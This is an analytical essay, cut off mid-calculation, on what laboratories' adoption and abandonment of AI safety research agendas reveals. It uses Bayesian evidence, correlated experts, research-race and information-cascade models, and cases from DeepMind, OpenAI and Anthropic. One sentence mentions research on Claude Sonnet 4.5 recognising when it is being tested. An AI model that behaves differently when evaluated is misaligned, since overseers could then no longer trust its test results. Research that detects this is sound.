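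Departures are more informative than adoptions because of these costs, but sometimes adopting an agenda is more expensive than leaving one, as when a laboratory has to hire ten people and build new software to pursue a method. If a laboratory in the model does this only when the score is above 1.5, it adopts 31% of good agendas and 7% of poor ones, so its adoption favours the agenda by the same ratio of 4.6. Two researchers who drop a side project after a month give up almost nothing, so outsiders should learn almost nothing from their departure.

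The quality of the private evidence matters as much as the cost. If an adopter has only skimmed the literature, its score might have a standard deviation of 2 instead of 1. With a bar of 0.5, it would adopt 60% of good agendas and 40% of poor ones, a ratio of only 1.5.

A laboratory's failure to adopt an agenda is also weak evidence about the agenda's quality, because laboratories can take up only a few of the agendas open to them. Suppose a laboratory would adopt 5% of good agendas and 2% of poor ones. It is then 2.5 times as likely to adopt a good agenda as a poor one, but almost equally likely to pass over either (95% and 98%).

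### Several laboratories moving together

How laboratories reached their decisions determines whether three or four leaving the same agenda in the same year is stronger evidence against it than one leaving. Goldman worked out the condition for a similar problem, in which a layperson has to choose between experts and finds more of them on one side.

Let H be the claim that an agenda is poor, and let X and Y stand for two laboratories each concluding that H is true. The likelihood ratio for both conclusions together is

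[P(X | H) / P(X | not H)] × [P(Y | X and H) / P(Y | X and not H)]

The left-hand bracket measures what an outsider learns from X alone, and the right-hand bracket measures what Y adds. Goldman's simplest example is a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. If X is the guru and Y is a follower, the right-hand bracket is 1, as it was for the neighbour who copied an umbrella. Even a thousand followers add no evidence beyond the guru's own opinion, although each is exactly as reliable as he is.

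This holds even if the followers don't always copy the leader. If Y goes along with X 80% of the time when H is true and 80% of the time when it is false, the bracket is still 1. Goldman calls such a person a "non-discriminating reflector". Y's agreement adds evidence only if Y is more likely to go along with X when H is true than when it is false.

He describes two ways that can happen. Y may reach the conclusion without relying on X, as a laboratory would if it ran its own experiments on SAEs. Or Y may start from X's reasons and look for flaws in them, as a laboratory would if it read DeepMind's post, took Marks's objection seriously, and still found the post persuasive. A laboratory that leaves only because DeepMind has left does neither. These departures look alike from outside, so anyone counting them has to find out how each laboratory decided.

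David Coady, in *When Experts Disagree*, argues that the principle isn't true in general and that Goldman's proof depends on an illegitimate assumption. Barnett, in *Belief Dependence*, discusses a related objection by the philosopher Lackey. In Barnett's example, a student called Chad copies Beth's answer in a logic exam. If Chad first satisfied himself that Beth was good at logic, his copying is evidence that she is reliable, and so gives some support to her answer.

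This objection matters for laboratories because their researchers often know one another's work well. If a rival team drops an agenda because DeepMind did, that may show that well-informed people trust DeepMind's judgement. The rival's decision is then evidence about DeepMind's reliability, so an outsider who was unsure about DeepMind should give it some weight, but it adds little for someone who already trusted the team.

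Barnett defends a version of the principle that depends on prediction. If learning one person's opinion would let an outsider predict another's with certainty, the two opinions together count only as much as one. This applies even when nobody has copied anybody. In one example, millions of people judge the sex of a chicken by its strut, while Dawn uses its head movements. Both methods are right 90% of the time, and nobody ever misapplies either. The millions judge a particular chicken to be male, and Dawn judges it to be female. Since everyone who uses the strut was bound to give the same answer, their opinions together count only as much as Dawn's, and the chicken is equally likely to be male or female.

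Interpretability researchers could easily all make the same mistake. If ten labs independently train sparse probes on SAEs and find that these probes perform worse than dense ones, the labs have repeated one kind of test ten times. The repetition guards against coding errors and odd datasets. But if Marks is right that sparse probes are an unfair test of SAEs, all ten results share that flaw.

### How many independent opinions there are

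Most laboratories fall somewhere between blind following and full independence. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a group of dependent sources gives as much information as some smaller number of independent ones. *Why Are Experts Correlated?* describes how they found that number for equally correlated experts, by calculating how uncertain a person would still be after consulting the group and then how many independent experts would leave the person equally uncertain.

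The calculation is short if the person simply averages the estimates. Let n laboratories each estimate how good an agenda is. Each estimate has an error with variance σ², and the errors of any two laboratories have correlation ρ. The error of the average then has variance

σ²(1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n

With m independent laboratories, the variance would be σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

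So ten laboratories with a correlation of 0.6 count as 10/6.4, or about 1.6 independent ones. The table gives m for other cases.

| Correlation ρ | 2 laboratories | 5 laboratories | 10 laboratories | Upper limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 2.0 | 5.0 | 10.0 | None |
| 0.1 | 1.8 | 3.6 | 5.3 | 10.0 |
| 0.3 | 1.5 | 2.3 | 2.7 | 3.3 |
| 0.6 | 1.3 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

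The upper limit is 1/ρ, however many laboratories join in. This surprised people who worked on combining forecasts. In *How Many Forecasters Do You Really Have?*, Morrison and Schmittlein (1991) tried to give an intuition for Clemen and Winkler's finding that one more correlated expert usually adds very little.

An outsider can roughly estimate the combined evidence from several departures by raising the likelihood ratio for one departure to the power m, the effective number of independent departures. If each departure has a ratio of 2, ten independent departures multiply the odds against an agenda by 2¹⁰, or 1,024. If the ten departures have a correlation of 0.6, they multiply the odds by only about 3.

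The parameter ρ measures the correlation between the laboratories' errors. Two laboratories that are usually right will usually agree, and this is no reason to discount them. Their agreement is weaker evidence if they tend to be wrong together, which is more likely when they test the same open models, rely on the same benchmarks, or hire from the same small group of researchers. The overlap in authors between DeepMind's post and the work by Kantamneni and colleagues is a mild example.

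The correlation of 0.6 is only an illustration, and counting departures can't give the true figure. *Why Are Experts Correlated?* notes that agreement between judges varies widely between fields, so a number measured among doctors, for example, may be wrong for AI laboratories. But the formula still helps decide where to look for more evidence. At a correlation of 0.6, going from five similar laboratories to ten adds less than 0.1 of an independent opinion, while adding one group that uses different methods, and whose errors are unrelated to theirs, adds a full independent opinion.

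### Exits from a research race

Economists have studied how much competitors can infer from each other's exits. *Competitive experimentation with private information* (Moscarini and Squintani, 2010) models two firms racing to make the same invention, with the whole prize going to the winner. Neither firm knows how promising the project is. Each gets one private signal about it at the start, then pays a running cost for as long as it stays. A firm that leaves can't come back. Each firm can see only whether anyone has won and whether its rival is still in the race.

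As time passes without a success, both firms become more pessimistic. Each stays while

prize × expected rate of success > running cost

where the expected rate of success depends on its own signal, the time that has passed, and what it can infer about its rival's signal. Moscarini and Squintani study equilibria in which a firm with a better signal plans to stay longer. In these equilibria, the moment at which a firm leaves shows exactly how good its signal was. While it stays, its rival knows only that the signal was better than some minimum, which rises over time.

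Suppose signals run from 0 to 10, with every value equally likely, and any firm with a signal below 4 would have left by the end of the second year. If we ignore the information from the lack of success so far, a firm whose rival is still there should assume that the rival's signal is between 4 and 10, or 7 on average. If the rival leaves at that moment, its signal must have been 4. The remaining firm's estimate immediately drops from 7 to 4, although nothing has happened in either firm's research.

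If the remaining firm was already planning to leave soon, this drop makes it leave immediately and regret not having left earlier. Moscarini and Squintani call this the "survivor's curse". Each firm had stayed partly because the other was staying, and each had overestimated what the other knew. A firm may also suffer a "quitter's curse" if it leaves because of its own poor signal, then sees its rival carry on and realises that it left too soon.

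In this model, the second firm would have stayed despite the first firm's exit if its own signal had been good enough. An outsider who sees both firms leave together therefore learns something about the second firm's evidence as well as the first's, but less than if the second had decided alone.

The model also implies that a firm's exit reveals its exact signal, while a decision not to enter reveals only that the signal was below some threshold. This is another reason to learn more from a laboratory that gives up an agenda than from one that never took it up.

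Moscarini and Squintani suggest a test for private information. If both firms could see both signals, a firm with higher costs would almost always leave before a firm with lower costs. So if firms with very different costs leave at about the same time, they may have been relying on each other's hidden evidence. Their example of research that several teams took up and then dropped is the "fifth generation" computer projects in Japan, the US, the UK and Europe, which ran from the 1980s to the early 1990s. But everyone could also see that the few machines these projects produced had failed commercially. The test is hard to use when public bad news could have driven everyone out at once, and DeepMind's March post was public bad news about SAEs.

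Alignment research differs from the model in other ways. The most serious is that each firm in the model knows its rival's costs and prize, and has no other project that might suddenly become more attractive. A rival therefore leaves only if it has become pessimistic about the project. Outsiders don't know what else a lab could be doing with its staff, so they can't infer what it believed from when it dropped a research direction. Moscarini and Squintani mention other models in which a firm's private information concerns only its own payoff. In those models, a firm's exit is no evidence about whether the project would work for anyone else.

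The model also assumes that firms guard their findings because only one can win. Safety teams compete for staff and credit, but any team can use a method that another publishes. DeepMind also explained its decision at length, so readers didn't have to infer its pessimism from its exit.

This openness may prevent some of the waste that occurs in a secret race. In an earlier version of the paper, Moscarini and Squintani (2007) found that pessimistic firms leave too early, so firms do too little research overall if society cares enough about getting results soon. In *Experimentation, Learning, and Preemption*, Hoppe-Wewetzer, Katsenos and Ozdenoren (2021) found that when it is uncertain whether a breakthrough is feasible, competing researchers may experiment more and leave people better off if they share the outcomes of their experiments than if they keep them private.

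Finally, exits in the model are complete and permanent. Moscarini and Squintani admit this is a strong simplification, but think it fits companies that close facilities and dismiss research teams. DeepMind's interpretability researchers, however, kept their jobs and tools, and left open a return to SAEs. Since returning would be fairly easy, they could leave on weaker evidence than a firm that has to dismantle a laboratory.

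## Why laboratories announce changes of direction

Outsiders seldom see a laboratory change direction. They hear about it if the laboratory announces it, or they notice months later that its papers on the old topic have stopped. The changes they know about are therefore a selected sample.

Suppose laboratories leave 100 agendas, 60 because the work is going badly and 40 because something better has come along. Laboratories are reluctant to admit failure, so they announce only 6 of the 60. An exciting new project helps with hiring, so they announce 20 of the 40. Better opportunities then account for 20 of the 26 announcements (77%), though they caused only 40% of the departures. Someone who relied on these announcements would underestimate how often agendas fail.

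### What a laboratory gains and loses by announcing

One reason to announce a change of direction is to attract recruits. In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, a report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) expected customers to pay little attention to progress in mechanistic interpretability, but thought that impressive work would help a company hire technical staff. A laboratory that has just taken up an agenda therefore has a reason to publicise it and describe it optimistically. It has much less reason to tell potential recruits about the agenda it gave up, so outsiders hear more about the agendas laboratories adopt than the ones they drop, and the accounts they hear are too favourable.

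A laboratory also benefits when outsiders do work that complements its own. If university groups follow DeepMind into interpreting models that reason at length, DeepMind can use their methods and datasets for free. This gives a laboratory a reason to recommend its new direction even if the field would learn more with researchers spread across several directions. The bias affects a laboratory's advice more than its reports of experiments.

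Regulation could bias announcements in either direction. Many governments are considering rules that would require companies to explain some of their AI systems' decisions. Delaney and colleagues suggest companies might worry that progress in interpretability would bring such rules sooner. Such a company would prefer to describe interpretability as distant. But if the rules are coming anyway, a company that leads in interpretability would find them easier to meet than its competitors, so it would prefer to describe the science as nearly ready. Nothing in DeepMind's posts or Anthropic's statements shows that either motive affected them, but an outsider can't rule either out.

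Candour about a change of direction can bring a team both credit and criticism. When the DeepMind team published its December 2025 post, Dan Hendrycks, a long-standing critic of mechanistic interpretability, thanked Nanda for writing it and remarked that most people "pivot quietly". He also called the outcome entirely foreseeable. Nanda was blunter in his talk on the change of direction, where he told the audience that he didn't think he had learned much in the first half of 2024, when his team was working on SAEs.

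A team gets this kind of credit most easily for a failure that taught it something and led to a new plan. Projects that fizzled out for no clear reason are harder to turn into a good blog post, so the failures that laboratories admit to have clearer causes and lessons than their failures as a whole.

Despite the benefits of announcing a change of direction, laboratories have two reasons to stay silent about failures. An announcement may embarrass the managers who approved the work, and rivals learn from it what to avoid.

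### What laboratories publish

If these incentives matter, they should affect the research that laboratories publish. Delaney and colleagues collected 80 papers on safe AI development that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. They sorted the papers into eleven areas and considered how work in each area would affect a company's reputation, its dealings with regulators, and the usefulness of its products.

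| Area | Papers | Main benefit to the company |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Improving how models learn from human feedback | 31 | More helpful products |
| Mechanistic interpretability | 19 | Hiring, and possibly compliance with future rules |
| Robustness to unusual or hostile inputs | 10 | Sales for high-stakes uses |
| Safety evaluations | 9 | Evidence for regulators |
| Reducing power-seeking | 3 | Little, since it may make products less capable |
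| Six other areas | 8 | Varies |

The areas with the clearest commercial benefits mostly have the most papers. This is only suggestive, because the same people counted the papers and judged the incentives. Interpretability is a partial exception, with many papers and mostly indirect benefits. Delaney and colleagues offer another explanation for it, which is that interpretability reflects Anthropic's particular values and history. They credit Anthropic with 12 of 17 interpretability papers. (Their full count is 19, so the 17 is probably left over from an earlier version that missed some papers.)

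The counts are also imprecise. Zach Stein-Perlman shared the study in a post on the forum LessWrong, *IAPS* (2024). Arthur Conmy of the DeepMind team looked through the papers in the area he knew and concluded in the comments that the data was probably fairly noisy. The study also counts minor and major papers equally.

In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) used an AI model to pick out safety and reliability papers published between January 2020 and March 2025, and found 383 from five companies and 795 from six American universities. The companies increasingly concentrated on alignment and on testing models before release, and gave less attention to problems that arise in use, such as bias. Only 4% of company papers dealt with high-stakes matters such as persuasion, misinformation, or medical and financial uses.

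Strauss and colleagues attribute this neglect largely to commercial incentives, since research on the harm a product does could hurt its sales or attract regulation. But universities have no such products to protect, and only 6% of the university papers dealt with the same matters, so most of the neglect must have other causes. One cause, which Strauss and colleagues also describe, is that outsiders can't get data on how people use these systems.

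Newer figures cover the whole field without separating out the laboratories. According to *Whose Safety?* (2026), work on interpreting and understanding models fell from 55.9% of safety papers in 2020 to 32.5% in 2025, while robustness, defence and related topics rose from 18% to 60%. The 2020 percentages are shaky because they could be based on as few as 34 papers. The number of papers on interpreting and understanding models may also have grown even as their share fell. Still, a decline over five years can't mainly be a response to DeepMind's March 2025 announcement.

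### Why dead ends go unreported

*The Role of Information in Innovation and Competition* (Ufuk Akcigit and Qingmin Liu, 2016) presents an economic model of two firms that hide their failures from each other. Each firm can work on a safe line of research or a risky one, which may lead to a valuable invention or a dead end. A firm can see when its rival succeeds, but it can't see when its rival hits a dead end or which line its rival is working on.

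A firm that finds a risky line of research is a dead end moves to the safe one and keeps quiet, because it gains if its rival stays stuck. The rival may then spend months finding the same dead end. If ten groups each need a year to discover that a method fails, the field uses ten years of work to learn something that one group could have shown in a year.

Silence can also lead a firm to make the opposite mistake and give up on a line of research that would have worked. As time passes with no success, each firm increasingly suspects that the other has found a dead end and quit. In the race that Moscarini and Squintani studied, by contrast, a firm could see whether its rival was still competing.

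Akcigit and Liu also examine a scheme that rewards firms for promptly sharing their findings. The rewards are necessary because each firm would otherwise prefer to keep its dead ends secret.

Safety teams have a weaker motive for secrecy than these firms. DeepMind gains nothing obvious if researchers at Anthropic waste a year on SAEs, and it loses whatever useful work they might have done instead. Delaney and colleagues list other reasons why companies leave safety research unpublished. Some of it also makes models more capable, so publishing it would help competitors or foreign governments. Some of it would show attackers how to get around a defence. And sometimes nobody wants to write a paper, which is probably the most common reason for not reporting a dead end.

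These reasons apply to some agendas much more than others. Interpretability work is relatively harmless to publish, so a laboratory that stops publishing it has probably cut back the work. Some work on robustness is riskier to publish, so if a laboratory stops publishing on defences against jailbreaks, it may have found one that works.

Companies appear to have become more secretive. Strauss and colleagues wrote in 2025 that companies were increasingly keeping findings internal and bringing research teams closer to product teams. They also noted that academics who work with a company typically need its approval to publish, so a university collaborator may be no freer than an employee to report a failure. Their data can't show how much companies withhold, though, because it consists of published work.

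### When an announcement is credible

*Cheap talk* is a statement that the speaker loses nothing by making and the listener can't check. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) works out how much a listener can learn from it when the speaker's interests differ somewhat from the listener's. Suppose a laboratory knows how much effort outsiders should put into an agenda, on a scale from 0 to 1 with every value equally likely, and wants them to put in 0.1 more than that. The laboratory would inflate any exact figure that outsiders believed, so they can't rely on exact figures, but they can believe a rough statement. If "low" means below 0.3 and "high" means above it, outsiders will respond with the average of each range, 0.15 or 0.65. When the true value is 0.3, the laboratory wants 0.4, exactly halfway between the two responses. It therefore prefers the response to "low"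 when the true value is below 0.3 and the response to "high" when it is above, so it has no reason to lie. If the laboratory wants at least 0.25 more than the true value, no such cut-off exists and outsiders learn nothing.

In this example, "low" is more informative than "high" because it covers a narrower range. A laboratory that says an agenda deserves little outside work, even though it benefits from that work, deserves more attention than one that praises the agenda.

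A *costly signal* is an action that is worth taking only if the claim behind it is true. Michael Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973) uses education as an example. Suppose able workers produce 2 and others produce 1, but employers can't tell them apart. A qualification takes effort worth 0.75 from an able worker and 1.5 from anyone else. If employers pay 2 to workers with the qualification and 1 to those without it, the extra 1 is worth the effort only for able workers. Employers can then rely on the qualification to identify able workers, even if the course taught nothing useful.

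For a laboratory, the equivalent of a qualification might be a pledge to spend $100 million on computing power for a research agenda. A laboratory that believes in the agenda expects to get research worth $80 million to it, so the pledge has a net cost of $20 million. A laboratory that only wants the publicity would lose the full $100 million. If the publicity is worth $50 million, only the first laboratory will make the pledge. But if nobody can tell whether a laboratory keeps its promise, the second can make the same pledge and spend nothing, so even a large pledge won't help outsiders tell the two apart.

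Promises to devote computing power to a line of research are particularly hard to check. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, notes that capability research, safety research and customers all compete for the same chips. He quotes Anthropic's description of its computing power as "a single, fungible pool", so a company can move chips from one use to another without outsiders noticing. A cloud provider can see whether a customer is training a model or running one, but it is harder to tell whether the training is for safety research, especially since real safety research can also make models more capable.

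A laboratory could make a promise of this kind credible only by giving up some of its freedom to change its plans. It could define the promised amount precisely and let an outside auditor see the records, so that breaking the promise would be embarrassing.

Dropping an agenda usually frees staff and chips, so the decision alone does little to show that a laboratory's stated reasons are sincere. The laboratory can make those reasons more credible by exposing them to refutation. It can release its data and tools so that rivals can look for mistakes, which is riskier if its real reasons were different. It can also say in advance what result would make it return to the agenda.

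### OpenAI's Superalignment programme

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to work out how to control AI systems smarter than all humans combined. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the chief scientist, led it with Jan Leike. The goal, as Shapira quotes it in *OpenAI Wants to Harness AI. It Should Pause Instead*, was to solve the core technical challenges within four years. OpenAI pledged to give the effort "20% of the compute we’ve secured to date over the next four years".

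For *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, Kahn (2024) spoke to six people familiar with the team, who all said it had never received anything close to the promised amount. It got a much smaller share through OpenAI's ordinary quarterly budget, and managers routinely turned down its requests for more. Nobody had told the team how to calculate the 20%. One of Kahn's sources said it could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or almost nothing until the last year.

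The ambiguity makes a fourfold difference. Suppose OpenAI's computing power doubled every year, from 1 unit in the first year to 8 in the fourth, for a total of 15. Using a fifth of the original unit each year would take 0.8 units, or about 5% of the total. Using 5% of the original unit each year would take 0.2 units, or about 1.3%. Few people who read "20%" in 2023 would have expected either figure.

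Kahn's sources were anonymous, and OpenAI did not respond to his request for comment. But Leike said publicly that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". The sources disagreed about when the trouble started. Five said it got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever and other board members tried to remove the chief executive, Sam Altman, and failed. Another said it had been there from the start. The team still published one set of experiments in December 2023, in which a weaker model controlled a stronger one.

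Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team, reassigning the remaining staff of about 25 within the company. The journalist Sharon Goldman (2024) cited a Bloomberg report that OpenAI would merge the team into its broader research. Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described an approach that emphasized testing models in development over theories about controlling future ones.

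Members of the group kept leaving OpenAI after the dispersal. By August, Fortune (2024) had named eight more people who had left after Sutskever and Leike, including the co-founder John Schulman. OpenAI later closed another safety team, AGI Readiness. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported court testimony from a former employee named Campbell, who said OpenAI had let members of the closed teams look for other jobs in the company, but that she saw none that would let her do the work she wanted. She also said OpenAI announced both closures at the end of 2024, but Kahn's report on Superalignment came out within days of Leike's resignation, so it is more reliable on when that team ended.

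Neither the launch nor the closure of Superalignment is much evidence about the merit of its research agenda. The launch committed OpenAI to almost nothing, because the pledge was too vague for anyone to hold the company to it. The closure followed a fight over control of the company, in which the team lost the one member with enough influence to argue for its share of chips. A team in that position could easily have closed even if its research was excellent.

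Outsiders also had trouble learning what had happened. Kahn reported that OpenAI's exit agreements allowed the company to take back departing employees' shares if they criticised it or acknowledged that the clause existed. Altman said that he hadn't known about the clause, that OpenAI had never enforced it, and that the company was changing its paperwork. Even if it is never enforced, such a clause discourages the people who know most about a change of direction from explaining it.

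### Amodei's interpretability target

In April 2025, a month after DeepMind announced that it was deprioritising SAE research, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for more work in the wider field of interpretability. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, he wrote that Anthropic aimed to have methods by 2027 that could reliably detect most problems in a model. He also hoped that researchers would develop something like an MRI scan for AI within five to ten years.

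The target has not been met, but its date has not yet arrived. Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5's tendency to recognise tests was progress of a kind, but it addressed only one problem and used a much simpler method than Amodei's comparison with MRI suggests.

It will be hard to judge in 2027 whether Anthropic has succeeded, because "reliably" and "most" have no agreed measure and nobody has a list of all the problems a model might have. Researchers could make the target testable by planting 100 known faults in a set of models and counting how many a separate team finds without being told what to look for.

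Amodei put some of his reputation at risk by naming a year, since people are likely to remember it. But Anthropic also gains if others take up interpretability, because it has published more on the subject than its main rivals and can hire the people who train in it. The essay is therefore good evidence that Anthropic intended to invest in interpretability, but much weaker evidence that the investment would succeed.

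Hendrycks and Hiscott made a related complaint in AI Frontiers the following month. They argued that the attention mechanistic interpretability receives should depend on its track record, rather than mainly on the sentiments of Anthropic's leadership and associated grantmakers. They too had an interest, since their article recommends representation engineering, a rival approach they had worked on.

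### DeepMind's invitation

In its December 2025 post, the Google DeepMind team described disappointing research and appealed to other researchers: "we call on people to join us".

The account is more credible than the request because it included an embarrassing admission and outsiders could check it. Anyone could repeat the main experiment on Gemma 2 9B, or use the SAEs in Gemma Scope 2 to look for successes the team had missed. Outsiders had no comparable way to check OpenAI's pledge.

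Asking others to join took the team almost no effort, and it stood to gain collaborators, future recruits and useful results. By December it also had a reason to stress the failings of SAEs, which supported the case for its new approach. This reason was weaker in March, when the team reported most of the same results without a general programme to promote. An outsider who wants to know how SAEs performed should therefore give more weight to the March post. For those deciding whether to join the pragmatic programme, the team's experiments are better evidence than its enthusiasm.

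## How an information cascade forms and breaks

When one group accepts an invitation like DeepMind's, the next group to decide sees two teams working on the new agenda instead of one, even if the second only copied the first. Economists showed in the early 1990s how such copying can continue indefinitely, even when everyone reasons correctly and only wants to choose well.

*A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) sets out the model that many later papers build on. Abhijit Banerjee independently published a similar model the same year.

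### Choosing one after another

In the model, people choose one at a time whether to adopt something, such as a research agenda. At the start, the agenda is equally likely to be good or poor. Each person has a private signal, a piece of evidence that nobody else sees and that is right more often than not. People can see what everyone before them chose, but not why.

Suppose each signal is right 70% of the time. A favourable signal then multiplies the odds that the agenda is good by 0.7/0.3, or 7/3, and an unfavourable one multiplies them by 3/7.

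Ann chooses first and has only her own signal to go on, so her choice reveals it. Suppose she adopts. Bob adopts too if his signal is favourable. If it is unfavourable, the two signals cancel out and he has no reason to prefer either choice. We assume he then follows his own signal, so his choice also reveals his signal.

If Ann and Bob both adopted, Carol knows that they had two favourable signals. Even if hers is unfavourable, the odds that the agenda is good are

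7/3 × 7/3 × 3/7 = 7/3

so she adopts whatever her signal. Dan, who chooses next, realises that Carol would have adopted anyway and learns nothing from her choice. He is in the same position as she was, so he adopts too, and so does everyone after him. This is an information cascade.

If Ann and Bob chose differently, Carol is in the position Ann was in, and she and the person after her may start a cascade. With these signals, an average of about 3.4 people use their own evidence before a cascade begins. The cascade is wrong about 16% of the time, however many people join later.

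The order of the signals can decide the outcome. Everyone adopts if the first two signals are favourable and the next two unfavourable, but everyone rejects if the same four signals arrive in reverse order.

Cascades form partly because people have only two choices. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) surveys thirty years of work on models of cascades, including some in which people choose from a continuous range. If someone can pick any number between 0 and 1, and does better the closer it is to the truth, their choice shows exactly how confident they are. Later people can work out each person's private signal, and the group eventually learns the truth. A laboratory that cuts a project from ten people to seven therefore reveals more about its confidence than one that can only keep the project or drop it.

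A wide range of choices doesn't always keep a group from settling on a wrong one, though. It can still happen in Banerjee's model, where the best option can lie anywhere on a line and anyone who misses it gets nothing, however close they came. Some people in the model have no signal. Others have one that is either exactly right or worthless, and they can't tell which.

### When a respected laboratory goes first

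A lab with better evidence than everyone else can start a cascade alone. Suppose a leading lab judges agendas correctly 80% of the time and its followers do so 70% of the time. If the leader drops an agenda that had seemed equally likely to be good or poor, the odds that the agenda is poor become 0.8/0.2, or 4 to 1.

A follower whose own experiments went well now faces odds of

4 × 3/7 = 12/7

or about 1.7 to 1, that the leader is right. The follower leaves, despite the good experiments. The next follower learns nothing from this and faces the same odds, so every follower leaves. The whole field is right exactly when the leader is right, which is 80% of the time.

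If 21 independent followers had instead judged the agenda alone and then voted, the majority would have been right about 97% of the time. Real laboratories' errors are correlated, so a real vote would do worse. No follower in the cascade made a mistake by copying, since it raised their own chance of being right from 70% to 80%. But it left the people who chose later worse off, because they couldn't learn what the earlier followers knew.

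The field does better if the leader waits for one follower to choose, because both choices then reveal evidence. If they disagree, the odds favour the leader's choice by only 1.7 to 1, so the next follower's evidence can still reverse them.

| Arrangement | How often the field ends up right |
| --- | --- |
| The leader chooses first, and followers see only earlier choices | 80% |
| One follower chooses first, then the leader, then everyone else | 86% |
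| 21 followers judge alone and then vote | 97% |
| The leader and 20 followers share all their evidence | 98% |

Some courts use this idea. Bikhchandani and colleagues note in their survey that judges on the Sanhedrin, the high court of ancient Israel, voted in reverse order of seniority, and that some modern courts, including US Navy courts, vote in a similar order.

A leader only slightly better than its followers can do more harm than a much better one. If the leader is right 71% of the time, followers who would be right 70% on their own copy it, so the field is also right 71% of the time. Without a leader, the field would be right about 84% of the time, or 75% if people with no reason to prefer either choice toss a coin, as they do in the 1992 paper.

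The leader's departure can start a cascade alone only if it is strong evidence. Labs leave many good agendas, so a departure might multiply the odds against the agenda by only 2. A follower with good results would then put the odds at 2 × 3/7, or 6/7, and stay. But if the first follower has poor results and leaves too, the odds rise to 2 × 7/3, or about 4.7 to 1, and everyone after that copies. People who overestimate what a departure reveals are therefore more likely to start a cascade by copying it.

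The model fixes the order in which people choose, but real laboratories can wait and see what others do. The best-informed have the least to gain from waiting. The survey describes a model by Zhang in which nobody knows how good anyone else's evidence is, so everyone waits until the person with the best evidence acts. Everyone else then follows immediately, so the rush reflects only one person's evidence.

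### Why a cascade breaks easily

After 100 followers have copied the leader, the public evidence still puts the odds that the agenda is poor at only 4 to 1. Suppose someone then publishes a result that is twice as likely if the agenda is good as if it is poor. The odds that it is poor fall to 2 to 1. A follower with a favourable private signal now faces odds of 2 × 3/7, or 6/7, and stays with the agenda, while one with an unfavourable signal faces odds of 2 × 7/3, or 14/3, and leaves.

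Even after the published result, the public evidence still favours the leader's decision. But followers' choices again depend on their own evidence, so others can learn from them. If the next follower stays, the public odds tip slightly in favour of the agenda, but if that follower leaves, copying resumes.

Any public result with a ratio above 12/7 (about 1.7) can break this cascade. A follower's private signal has a ratio of 7/3 (about 2.3), so publishing one good result would break the cascade. A follower who kept that result private would still copy the leader.

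Other kinds of conformity grow stronger as more people join. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch contrast cascades with cases in which people punish dissenters or benefit from using the same technology as everyone else. If a field's consensus survives several good contrary results, something other than a rational cascade, such as the fear of being wrong alone, is probably sustaining it.

It may also survive because people count copies as independent evidence. Suppose a newcomer sees the leader and two followers leave, and thinks all three decided separately. The newcomer puts the odds that the agenda is poor at

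4 × 7/3 × 7/3 = 21.8

when they are really still 4. It would now take a public result with a ratio above 9.3, instead of 1.7, to make the newcomer's own favourable evidence count. Each further copy would raise this threshold, so the cascade would become harder to break as it grew.

### Publishing reasons

In the model, the leader's departure already reveals its signal, so explaining the decision adds no information. Real explanations are more useful because readers can find flaws in them. If a follower reads the leader's experiments and concludes that their ratio is 1.5 instead of 4, the follower's own good results are enough to justify staying.

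Even then, the rest of the field learns much more if followers publish their evidence too. In the table, sharing everyone's evidence raises the field's accuracy from 80% to 98%. Almost all of this gain comes from the followers' evidence, because their choices had revealed nothing about it.

Sharing only some of the evidence may not prevent a wrong cascade. In their 2021 survey, Bikhchandani and colleagues compare seeing a predecessor's evidence to having a better signal of one's own, which makes a wrong cascade less likely but still possible. If, before anyone has chosen, someone publishes a result slightly more reliable than any individual's private signal, everyone may follow that result and never reveal what they know.

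A field can also get stuck when everyone can see the results of every choice. In one of the survey's examples, the first option yields either 1 or −1 and the second yields either 2 or −2. People try the first option, find that it yields 1, and have some reason to expect the second to do badly, so they never try it, even if it would have yielded 2. Likewise, once everyone has left a research agenda, nobody runs the experiment that would show it had become workable.

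### When some evidence is much stronger

So far, all the followers have had equally strong evidence. In practice, one might have a vague impression and another a nearly decisive experiment. Lones Smith and Peter Sørensen showed in 2000 that such differences can prevent permanent mistakes. In this kind of model, a group is certain to settle on the right choice eventually only if there is no limit to how strong a person's private evidence can be.

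Suppose each follower's evidence is a number s between 0 and 1, with higher numbers counting against the leader. The density of s is 2s if the leader is wrong and 2 − 2s if the leader is right, so high values are more common when the leader is wrong. The likelihood ratio against the leader is then s/(1 − s), which grows without limit as s approaches 1.

When the odds favour the leader by 4 to 1, a follower refuses to copy only if s is above 0.8. This happens 36% of the time if the leader is wrong and 4% of the time if it is right. A refusal is therefore nine times as likely if the leader is wrong, so it shifts the odds from 4 to 1 for the leader to 9 to 4 against it.

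Copying now carries some information too, because it shows that the follower had no overwhelming contrary evidence. Each copy adds 2 to the odds that the leader is right, so they rise from 4 to 1 before any copying to 24 to 1 after ten copies. But if the leader is wrong, there is still a 15% chance that all ten followers copy it.

If the strength of the evidence is limited, however, a cascade may never break. In another of the survey's examples, no private signal has a ratio above 3, so no one would refuse to follow a leader with odds of 4 to 1 in its favour. Whether a real field has such a limit is hard to tell, because someone who has never seen a decisive experiment can't rule out that one will eventually turn up, though the wait could be very long.

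These calculations suggest taking a refusal to follow seriously if the group knew about the leader's decision and is usually careful. But some people refuse because they overrate their own evidence. A follower who counts a favourable signal twice would face odds of

4 × 3/7 × 3/7 = 0.73

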